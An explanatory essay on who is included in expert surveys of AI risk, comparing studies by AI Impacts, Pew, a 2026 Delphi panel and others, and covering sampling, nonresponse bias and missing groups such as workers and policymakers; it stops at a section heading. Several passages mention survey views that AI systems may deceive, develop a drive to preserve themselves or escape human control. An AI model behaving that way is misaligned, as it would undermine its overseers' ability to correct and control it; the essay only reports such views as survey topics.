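# Whose views count in AI safety debates: critics, social scientists, policymakers and workers in studies of expert opinion

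## What are expert-opinion studies, and who is said to be missing from them?

In expert-opinion studies of artificial intelligence (AI) risk, researchers ask selected people what harm AI may do, how likely that harm is and how soon it could come. This is a form of expert elicitation, which means collecting experts' judgements, often as probabilities, where data are scarce. Journalists and policymakers quote the results, usually as a single figure. Most of the studies survey people who build AI systems, research their safety or have a good record as forecasters. Critics complain that the studies include too few kinds of people.

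Studies of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future, rely on opinion because there are no past cases to count. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires. The lack of data is less severe for some other AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk. They point out that records of past cybercrime can partly guide an estimate. No historical rates exist for AI systems that pursue unintended goals or for an extreme concentration of power, and the specialists disagreed more about these risks.

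*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early attempt to survey experts about AI. Some people worried about machines more capable than humans, while others thought the idea was science fiction. To find out how opinion was distributed, the two philosophers sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Researchers have since settled on roughly four ways of studying expert opinion.

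### Four kinds of study

In a mass survey, researchers send one questionnaire to thousands of people and report the results as percentages or medians. They need a sampling frame, which is a list of people to choose invitees from, and no ready list of AI researchers exists. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) built one. They collected 43,325 AI articles from a website where researchers post papers before journals review them, identified 165,226 authors, and wrote to 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024. Recipients began 7,595 questionnaires, a published response rate of 7.6%. The final analysis used 4,260 sets of answers, from about 4.3% of the people on the mailing list.

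In one question, the team asked respondents what single thing about AI worried them most. The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories and put 3% under existential risk. That percentage depends on the sorting, since "alignment and control" was a separate category, with 4%. It also depends on the question, because a researcher may think extinction quite possible and still worry more about fake news.

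Interview studies cover fewer people in order to learn the reasons behind their views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of 182 invited researchers, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, about AI systems that could take over AI research itself. The team found people through papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations. One author read the transcripts and tagged recurring ideas, and a language model sorted the interviewees into positions for the charts. Twenty of the 25 regarded the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The team says this does not show a consensus among researchers in general, since it picked the sample for variety of opinion within an elite.

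In a Delphi study, anonymous panellists answer the same questions over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons between rounds, and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The average probability they gave to catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the risks if governments and companies take no further precautions against AI risks.

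An average of 10% could mean that every panellist put 10 of their 100 points on catastrophe, or that one in ten put all 100 there and the rest put none. Panellists rated only the risks they knew about, so each average is based on between 34 and 163 people's answers. "Catastrophic" started at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, far short of extinction.

A forecasting panel questions the same people repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does this every month with AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate predictions rather than their knowledge of the subject. The headline figure is usually the median, which has as many answers above it as below. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*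 (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defines AGI as a system that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all of their non-physical work, at a comparable cost. The median year for that agreement, if it happens, is 2050. Shortening this to "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition.

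One advantage of panels is that some of their forecasts can later be checked. In the same round, experts estimated the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median estimate was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, new test results showed a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction this way, and skill at predicting benchmarks is weak evidence that someone can predict catastrophe.

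*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that repeated questioning also helps to separate real changes of mind from noise. The overview lists persistent weaknesses of expert surveys: the wording of a question affects the answers, estimates move towards a number respondents have already seen, and the results depend on who is asked. The dispute about missing groups concerns this last weakness.

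### Safety on whose terms

Who counts as an expert depends on how one defines the subject. Two research fields deal with harm from AI. AI safety aims to prevent harm from AI systems, and has historically centred on advanced systems and catastrophe. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems in use, such as lending software that rejects one group more often than another. Members of the two fields have clashed over priorities and remedies, although *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds considerable overlap in the outcomes they want.

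In July 2023, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, brought the argument to the journal *Science* in a one-page editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They argued that research priorities were being set around a technical agenda that could not answer the critical questions. At the time, the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models and was planning an international summit. AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

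Lazar and Nelson asked for a sociotechnical approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it. A purely technical project might train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. A sociotechnical one would also examine who can get a version without the refusals, what the company gains by releasing early, and who has the power to stop it. Their editorial also widened the list of things to protect to include human rights, social justice and democracy. Albergotti (2024) quotes this passage in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*.

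At a Stanford workshop he co-organised that November, Lazar called for combining technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of extinction from AI for well over a decade, opposes the wider definition. He told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different problems and need different names. Nelson replied that safety work had always covered a broad range of harms, and that the British government was the one narrowing it. Yudkowsky's point has some merit for survey design, because nobody could interpret the result of a question that mixed loan bias with extinction. But researchers who used separate names would still have to decide whom to survey about each problem.

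Lazar and Nelson were writing about research priorities, but their complaint also applies to opinion studies, because whoever writes a questionnaire decides which harms the respondents can talk about. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take a survey by the organisation AI Impacts, which asks for the probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable. He read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the framing itself promotes the idea of an existential threat.

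### The four groups

Dietterich belongs to the first of the groups usually named as missing, the critics of AI safety. There are two kinds of critic, who often disagree with each other. Some think the risk of catastrophe is overstated. They may know where current methods fail, or why a trend should not continue forever. This view is common in machine learning. In Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57, against 1.57 for safety researchers. Safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the sample, so their average is rough, but the gap is wide. A study that recruited only from the safety field would include few people who hold this view.

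The other critics think present harms are neglected. They can contribute knowledge of whom working systems have already harmed, and how. One of them is Brian Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said in November 2023 that AI safety must cover the "full spectrum" of risk, including threats to individuals and communities. Many applauded, but Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that the speech still based policy on the idea of "safe AI".

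Critics of this sort can be missing from a survey even if no one excludes them. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from 59 people attending a "Summit on Existential Security". One reader commented that AI ethicists were unlikely to show up to an event with that name. Survey methodologists would call this coverage error, which arises when some relevant people are not in the sampling frame and so cannot be chosen. Dietterich's refusal is a different problem because he was on the list. Refusals cause nonresponse bias if the people who refuse think differently from those who answer.

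Social scientists study how firms, labour markets and institutions respond to a new technology, and much of the harm from AI would come through these. They also study expertise. O'Donovan and colleagues, who work in a department of science and technology studies, cite research predicting that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step away. That would be a reason to distrust confident estimates from outside the laboratory, perhaps including those of social scientists. Bryan, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) did include some social scientists, questioning academic economists alongside AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public, although their subject was the US economy and economics is only one social science.

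Policymakers know what a legislature will pass, what an agency can enforce and how long either takes. Forecasts of harm usually depend on guesses about these things. Saeri and colleagues admitted staff of government AI agencies. LEAP includes policy researchers, but they may see policy differently from the officials who have to carry it out.

Workers see what an AI system does on the job, including the errors they correct by hand, the targets it sets, and the tasks it was supposed to remove but did not. Their unions can compare many workplaces and know what employers will concede. Workers are among the affected groups, the people who bear the effects of AI systems without deciding how they are built or used. The Delphi panel rated "affected stakeholders", a category that includes employees subject to AI decisions, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks. Yet to join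 the panel, people needed either two years in a relevant post, such as one at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government AI agency, or three substantive research contributions. Years of working under an AI scheduling system did not count. The researchers set this requirement because telling 24 technical risks apart takes specialist knowledge, but that reason does not cover another question they asked, which was who is vulnerable.

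### Three claims in one complaint

"These groups are missing" can mean that they are absent from the studies, which is a matter of fact. It can also mean that leaving them out makes the findings less accurate, or that it makes the findings a less legitimate basis for decisions that bind people who had no say. Writers often shift between these claims, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

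Suppose a panel of twenty machine-learning researchers estimates what share of customer calls AI systems will handle without human help in 2030. Anyone can check the list of members and see that it includes no call-centre workers. If the panel correctly estimates 60%, and the figure only ever appears in an engineering journal, then the workers' absence has not made the estimate worse, and nobody has much of a claim to be heard.

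If a labour ministry used the same figure to decide who gets money for retraining, the workers could object that officials had made decisions about their future without hearing them. That objection would be valid even though the figure is correct.

Suppose instead that the true share is 30%, because many people call only after the software has failed them, which any call-centre worker could have told the researchers. If an investor had ordered the estimate for private use, the workers' absence made it less accurate but was unfair to nobody. If the panel had included three call-centre workers, the claim that they were missing would be false, but it could still be true that leaving them out would have made the estimate worse or the ministry's decision less fair.

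A study of expert opinion can be accurate about the world or about what a certain group believes. Karanam, who worked on the University College London survey with O'Donovan, says its answers are valuable for what they reveal about researchers' current perceptions of risk, and does not claim that they have predictive power. By that standard, a survey of AI researchers can leave out nurses and still be accurate, provided nobody presents it as the view of experts in general. But a forecast that AGI will arrive around 2050 is a claim about the world, so the knowledge of an absent group could change the answer.

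At the Stanford workshop, researchers from Google DeepMind presented rules for AI behaviour based on focus groups with people from marginalised communities. Valenzuela and Harding report that the audience questioned how far a process run by a leading AI developer could confer democratic legitimacy. The speakers shared some of that worry, and also stressed that advocacy groups may bring "situated knowledge", meaning what people know from their own position. The Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* calls such groups a notable omission from much AI safety work, but leaves open what role they should have.

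Including people in a survey may not be enough to provide legitimacy. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples but did not use the word consistently, and in 38 the researchers designed the questions without feedback from participants. The reviewers use the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder, which ranks forms of citizen participation on eight rungs. They place attitude surveys on the fourth, "consultation", in which people give their views and someone else decides. Adding workers to a sampling frame could therefore improve a forecast while doing little to address the complaint about legitimacy.

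## Who has been asked in the main studies of AI risk?

A person's opinion counts in an expert survey only if they are in the sampling frame, meet the eligibility rule, receive an invitation and reply to it. The eligibility rule may require a publication, a job or a place of residence. The remedy for a missing group depends on which of these conditions excludes it. Offering a larger payment for taking part will not bring in union officials who are not in the sampling frame, and adding more critics to the frame may not produce more replies if critics delete their invitations.

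AI Impacts used a narrow list of authors and worked hard to get replies. Pew Research Center used a much wider list. The 2026 Delphi study accepted volunteers but checked their credentials.

### AI Impacts: authors at six venues

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report the October 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They listed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal, about 21,800 people, and found email addresses for 92% of them. After some messages bounced, 18,459 working addresses remained.

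The team first tested two invitations on small groups, one offering $50 and the other nothing. The $50 offer drew substantially more replies, so the team extended it to everyone, though in some countries people could only pass the money on to a charity. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes. After at least four reminders, the team had 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. That is respectable for a mailing of this size. The team cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% but predicts only about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people.

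Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then say how likely various long-run outcomes were. The headline result was a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. On three other questions, which asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

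Respondents gave these answers in autumn 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT was released. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047. In the previous year's survey, the date was 2060. Because the forecast moved thirteen years in one year, the 2023 figures are better read as a record of what published AI researchers thought that autumn than as a lasting expert view.

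A sociologist, a civil servant or a truck driver could take part only if they had written a paper for one of the six venues. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, but of these four groups they invited only AI researchers on the basis of their occupation. They also asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, the respondents' own field. They may be right, but people in other occupations, such as surgeons, might also have named their own field.

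Critics who think people exaggerate the danger were well represented. The team asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Critics who study present harms were less likely to be on the list, because none of the six venues specialises in fairness or accountability.

### Did worried researchers reply more often?

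The 5% figure might be too high if researchers who fear catastrophe were more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit at the questions about extinction. Safety researchers probably did reply more often than others, but there are not many of them. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

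Grace's best argument is that people who had thought about these impacts "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%. Someone who has barely considered the subject is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote a view of it. The paper's appendix gives inconsistent figures for people who had thought a lot about the subject. In one table, 71% of them gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little, which would suggest a large effect of prior interest. But the same appendix puts the median for those who had thought a lot at 5%, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong.

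This check does not account for people who did not take part because they disliked the subject, as Thomas Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined could say why, but only twelve did. Two of them wanted to prevent effects they expected such research to have, namely support for slowing AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". These worries closely match those of the two kinds of critic described earlier.

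Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that a tenth of non-respondents might have declined to take part because of their opinions. Grace doubts the share is that high and expects little effect even if it is. A rough calculation also suggests the effect would be small. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If a tenth of the 15,681 non-respondents would all have given less than 5%, and the rest think like the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would drop to 53% and the median would not change.

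The margin is small, though. If 48% of the non-repliers would have given 5% or more, instead of 58%, the median for the whole list would fall below 5%, although many researchers on it would still take the danger seriously.

The team compared public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry had replied at 61% of the average rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%. Most of these characteristics had little connection with respondents' forecasts. But the team could look up only the employers and publications of people who had not replied, not their opinions of AI risk.

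Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety research, paid for the survey, and some critics suspect that the results were meant to please it. Grace answers that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to flatter anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to raise the response rate.

### Pew: speakers and authors at 21 conferences

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, wanted to survey people who study the social effects of AI as well as people who build it. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) drew their list of experts from 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. Some were technical, others covered AI in business, finance, health care or government, and several dealt with ethics, including the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. Brian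 Kennedy says in Pew's *Q&A* about the study that the team also tried to reach groups that are underrepresented in computing. They therefore included meetings such as Black in AI and Latinx in AI, which take place alongside a large machine-learning conference.

A critic of present harms, a social scientist or a government official could get onto Pew's survey list without having written a technical paper. The eligibility rule was also loose, requiring only that people live in the United States and do work or research related to AI. The list had 8,377 people, and Pew found email addresses for 7,933 of them. Very few people answered the first invitations, sent in August 2024. The team waited for the academic year to begin, tested a $25 gift card and then offered it to everyone. The survey was completed by 1,013 people, a response rate of 12%.

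The people who replied were much less varied than the list. Two-thirds of them worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. Forty per cent were students. Only 4% worked for a nonprofit organisation and 2%, or about twenty people, for a government, which was too few for Pew to report either group separately. Some of the critics, including Brian Chen of Data & Society, work in the nonprofit sector.

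The way Pew built its list may partly explain this. Pew took every author from conferences that had published their papers and the speakers from those that had not. A big technical conference can supply thousands of names this way, and a meeting on algorithms in government perhaps a few dozen. Officials and campaigners may also have been less willing to reply. Pew gives the employers of the people who answered but not of the people it invited, so readers cannot tell how much each factor mattered.

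Pew also cannot correct the imbalance afterwards. When it surveys the American public, it uses official statistics on age, sex and education to give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. No such statistics exist for AI experts, so McClain and colleagues leave the expert answers unweighted and warn that they represent only the people who gave them. For example, 56% of the experts who responded expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The 56% cannot be taken as the share of all AI experts who hold that view.

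Black experts were 2% of respondents to Pew's survey, too few to analyse. Pew partly made up for this by holding 30 follow-up interviews with roughly equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts. All 30 had already answered the survey, so the interviews could not add anyone missing from the conference list.

Pew did not include workers as a category in its list of experts. It asked a representative sample of 5,410 US adults many of the same questions, and that sample must include thousands of people whose jobs AI may change. Readers can therefore compare experts with the public, but Pew treats what these workers know about their own work as public opinion.

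### The Delphi study: volunteers with credentials

Saeri and colleagues emailed people in their own database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put a self-nomination form online, and approached professional networks. They could track 826 of the invitations, and 163 of those people (20%) completed the survey. There is no response rate for the form and the networks because nobody knows how many people they reached.

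A union official could therefore have volunteered, but the entry requirement would probably have excluded someone whose experience was ten years of negotiating over warehouse software. Of the 272 panel members, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years.

The panel included policymakers from national governments and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study. But of the 227 panellists who gave their type of employer, only 12 (5.3%) worked in government and 9 at a leading AI company. Of the 211 who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America, 3 (1.4%) in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 2 (0.9%) in Africa. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a panel may be more worried about AI than other experts are.

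If governments and companies take no further precautions, the panel expected the gravest harm from these five risks:

- AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design
- competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems
- weapons and cyberattacks that make use of AI
- concentration of power in the hands of those who own AI systems
- false information

Their average scores all lay between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale of severity, so the order among them means very little.

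The panellists rated each risk again, assuming that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Five risks still had an average probability of catastrophe above 10%. Three came from the list above: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power. The others were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. The panellists' definition of the last risk covered lost jobs, worse jobs and workers' exploitative dependence on their employers.

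A panel of AI risk specialists, with no places reserved for workers, still put harm to workers among the risks that are hardest to reduce. This is evidence that such panels consider more than the risk of losing control of AI. But only 66 panellists rated inequality and unemployment, and the published figures do not include how many of them had studied labour markets or represented employees.

Panellists saw affected groups and AI users as the most vulnerable, but placed most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave affected groups low to moderate scores for responsibility, and one panellist said these groups "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

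Staff of governments and leading AI companies, who would have to do most of the work, made up only 21 of the 227 panellists with a known type of employer. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement over responsibility as largely normative, meaning it depends more on values than on facts. The need for specialist knowledge is therefore a weak reason to exclude affected groups from this question too.

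### Seven studies compared

The table compares these three studies with four others: the University College London survey of AI authors, Field's survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, and the survey of AI safety leaders at a summit. A dash marks a missing entry, not a zero.

| Study | Who could take part | Respondents | Response rate | Fieldwork | Critics | Social scientists | Policymakers | Affected workers |
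|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (Grace and colleagues) | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2023 | Sceptics present; critics of present harms not counted | Only as AI authors; not counted | Only as AI authors; not counted | Only as AI authors |
| University College London | Authors of AI papers posted online | 4,260 analysed | 7.6% began; 4.3% analysed | 2024 | Only as AI authors | Only as AI authors | Only as AI authors | Only as AI authors |
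| Field | AI experts, including academics, industry staff and safety researchers | 111 | – | By 2025 | Sceptics present | – | – | – |
| Pew (McClain and colleagues) | US-based authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences | 1,013 | 12% | 2024 | Invited; not counted | Invited; not counted | 2% in government | Only as authors or speakers |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers; also superforecasters and the public | – | – | Monthly | – | Economists | Policy researchers | Among the public |
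| Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | People with two years in an AI risk post or three research contributions | 272 | 20% of tracked invitations | 2025 | Not counted | Admitted; not counted | 5.3% in government | Only with AI risk credentials |
| AI safety leaders | People at a summit on existential security | 59 | – | 2026 | Only as attendees | Only as attendees | Only as attendees | Only as attendees |

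Workers are excluded at the earliest stage. The surveys of authors leave them out of the sampling frame, and the Delphi study's eligibility rule excludes most of them, so better invitations or larger payments would not change this.

Few policymakers have been asked, for reasons that vary by study. Surveys that draw on lists of machine-learning authors leave out nearly all of them. Pew and the Delphi team included policymakers, but Pew ended up with about twenty people and the Delphi team with twelve. "Government" is also an imprecise label for policymakers, since it includes scientists in state laboratories.

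Most of these studies do not count social scientists, so it is harder to tell where they drop out. Grace and colleagues compare respondents by region, time in the field, citations and whether they work in industry or a university. Pew breaks down its respondents by sex, race, age, education, employer and years spent on AI. The Delphi team recorded which of the 24 risks each panellist knew about. None of the three published a breakdown by academic discipline or union membership.

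Some groups may have taken part in these studies without being recorded. The Delphi paper names 188 authors, many of whom served on the panel, and gives their affiliations. These include business schools and a faculty of economics, so some social scientists almost certainly took part. No trade union appears among the affiliations, but dozens of authors describe themselves only as independent. University staff and software engineers can also belong to unions, so some survey respondents may have been members without anyone knowing it. The evidence does show that nobody recruited workers or their representatives for what they know about work.

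Critics are more likely to be surveyed than the other groups. Those who think the danger is overstated publish at the main AI venues, so they are invited and often respond. A sample drawn from technical venues is more likely to miss critics who study present harms, but Pew's choice of conferences shows that researchers can include them. Some critics decline because they object to the questions, and a survey team cannot solve that by inviting more people or offering a larger gift card.

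## How far do the answers depend on who is asked?

A missing group changes a survey's average only if its members would have answered differently, and then only in proportion to their share of the population. A short formula for nonresponse bias combines the two:

bias of the respondents' mean = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people to rate a statement from 1 to 5, and the 100 who reply give a mean rating of 3.0. If the other 900 would have averaged 2.5, the bias is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the mean for all 1,000 is 2.55. If the 900 would also have averaged 3.0, there is no bias, despite the 10% response rate. The researchers know the response rate, but they can only guess at the difference between the two groups because they don't have the nonrespondents' answers.

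The response rate alone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) reports that a review of 59 studies found very little correlation between the two. In another study, researchers compared a quick survey with a 25% response rate to a slower one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons.

Nonresponse distorts results more when the subject of a survey also affects who replies. Americans who do volunteer work are more willing to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates usually contain too many volunteers. Statisticians often correct such imbalances by weighting. Weighting by sex worked for a survey on adult education that more women than men answered, but weighting does not correct the excess of volunteers, because they reply more often than other people of the same age, sex and education.

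Worry about AI could work in the same way. If worried professors are more likely to reply than equally senior professors who are not worried, weighting by seniority will not correct the bias, and no mailing list records who is worried. The *Statistical Standards* of the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) require staff to check any survey with a response rate below 85% for nonresponse bias before releasing it. One permitted check compares characteristics known for everyone on the list, such as region or employer, but NCES warns that these are often only weakly related to the survey's main questions. None of the known response rates for the AI surveys described so far is above 20%.

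### Why weighting cannot restore a missing group

People who are not in the sampling frame cause coverage error instead. The formula has the same form, but it uses the share of the target population (the people the researchers want to describe) that is missing from the frame in place of the share that did not reply.

Weighting multiplies the answers a survey has already collected. If women are half of a population but gave a quarter of the answers, each woman's answer can count twice and each man's two-thirds. Weighting cannot do the same for warehouse workers who are a tenth of the population but gave no answers, because there are none to multiply. Researchers could give more weight to respondents who resemble warehouse workers in age and region, but this would assume that a 30-year-old machine-learning author from Ohio thinks about automation the same way as a 30-year-old warehouse worker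 from Ohio.

The formula also limits how much a small group can change the mean. Suppose a survey gives a mean of 3.15 on a five-point scale and leaves out a tenth of the target population. If everyone in that tenth would have chosen 1, the true mean would be 2.94, and if they would all have chosen 5, it would be 3.34. A group that small could still know of a danger that nobody else had thought of, but averaging the answers would not be a good way to find out about it.

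### The same opinions in different proportions

Field's survey shows how much the mix of respondents can matter. Invitations went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Most of the safety researchers among them came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, England, which also funded the survey.

Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Just 2% had never heard of logistic regression, a basic statistical method, or knew only its name. The same was true of 63% for "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping themselves running, whatever their final goal is. It was true of 58% for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. According to the paper's abstract,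 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Respondents also rated nine statements drawn from objections AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews, and the ratings formed two clusters. People who agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that people can always turn AI off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this view "AI as controllable tool". In the opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

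These clusters are tendencies, and many people do not fit fully into either. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% called such risks overstated, so at least one in five must have agreed with both statements.

The averages reported earlier for "catastrophic risks are overstated" were 1.57 for safety researchers, 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff, where 3 is neutral. The table combines these averages in three different proportions.

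| Mix of respondents | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Field's sample | 10% | 72% | 18% | 3.15 |
| Without safety researchers | 0% | 80% | 20% | 3.33 |
| Half safety researchers | 50% | 40% | 10% | 2.45 |

Everyone's opinions are the same in every row, but a journalist could report from the first row that AI experts lean slightly towards thinking the risks are overstated, and from the last that they reject the idea. Leaving out the safety researchers changes the result much less, because they make up only a tenth of the three groups. Nobody knows the correct proportions, so whoever decides whom to invite in effect chooses them.

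The average for safety researchers is even rougher than their small share of the sample suggests. At 9.3%, they would be about ten of the 111 people. But the published shares for all the occupations exactly fit a total of 86, which would make eight safety researchers. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, because every average reported for the group is a whole number of sevenths. Their scores would then add up to 11, so at least three of them chose 1. If one of those three had chosen 5 instead, the group's average would have been 2.14, and the 2.45 in the table would have been 2.74.

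### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, people who know the research would give more worried survey answers because they are better informed. The main evidence is that people more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less inclined to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one), so differences in familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

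The same correlation would appear if the worry came first. Someone who already fears losing control of AI has a reason to read about it, apply for a safety fellowship and learn the vocabulary there. The few safety researchers in the sample, most of them from one such fellowship, may account for part of the correlation.

An experiment within the survey offers a limited test of whether people are unconcerned because they have not met the arguments. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, wrote one of them. Bill Joy's covered the dangers of several technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's described a dramatic near future. The fourth passage was a magazine article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction. If unfamiliarity were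 the reason, the three warnings should have raised concern more than the article did. Concern rose slightly overall, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the four passages had similar effects.

This is weak evidence against Field's explanation, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and nobody learns a research field from five minutes of reading. Some written comments are also hard to explain by unfamiliarity. One respondent objected that a passage's authors "extrapolate naively from a graph", which is a reason for rejecting an argument the person had just read. And 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, although most respondents barely knew the technical term for this idea.

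The survey does not show whether people who know the AI safety literature are more concerned because of what they learned from it or because of whatever led them to read it. A better test, which no one has yet run, would offer a course in AI safety to a random half of the people who apply for it and compare their opinions with those of the other half a few months later.

### Asking people who work on existential risk

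The survey held before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security is an extreme case of such selection. In February 2026, the organisers questioned their guests, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers. The median probability given for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Nine of the 59 guests who agreed to publication put the probability at 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the median answer to two of the three direct questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI authors.

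Who was asked is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The surveys were more than two years apart, and their questions were not identical. The guests also disagreed about what they were estimating. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, while another asked how much control most people have over their lives today.

Comparing AGI forecasts avoids some of these problems, because the two surveys were only a few months apart. The median guest saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put it at 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. The guests' definition also covered physical work, which several said had made their dates later, but the institute's definition set a higher standard for office work, requiring a system to outperform nine in ten professionals.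 The definitions alone can't easily explain a 17-year difference.

The organisers acknowledged that people who work on existential risk have probably already concluded that it deserves attention. One commenter went further and estimated that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also complained that widely read memos had urged guests to prioritise the risk of people using AI to seize power, and 73% of respondents then wanted more resources for that problem. An organiser replied that many guests had probably formed their views before reading the memos. Whether or not the memos influenced the answers, the 25% figure comes from one part of the safety field.

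### When different professions give similar answers

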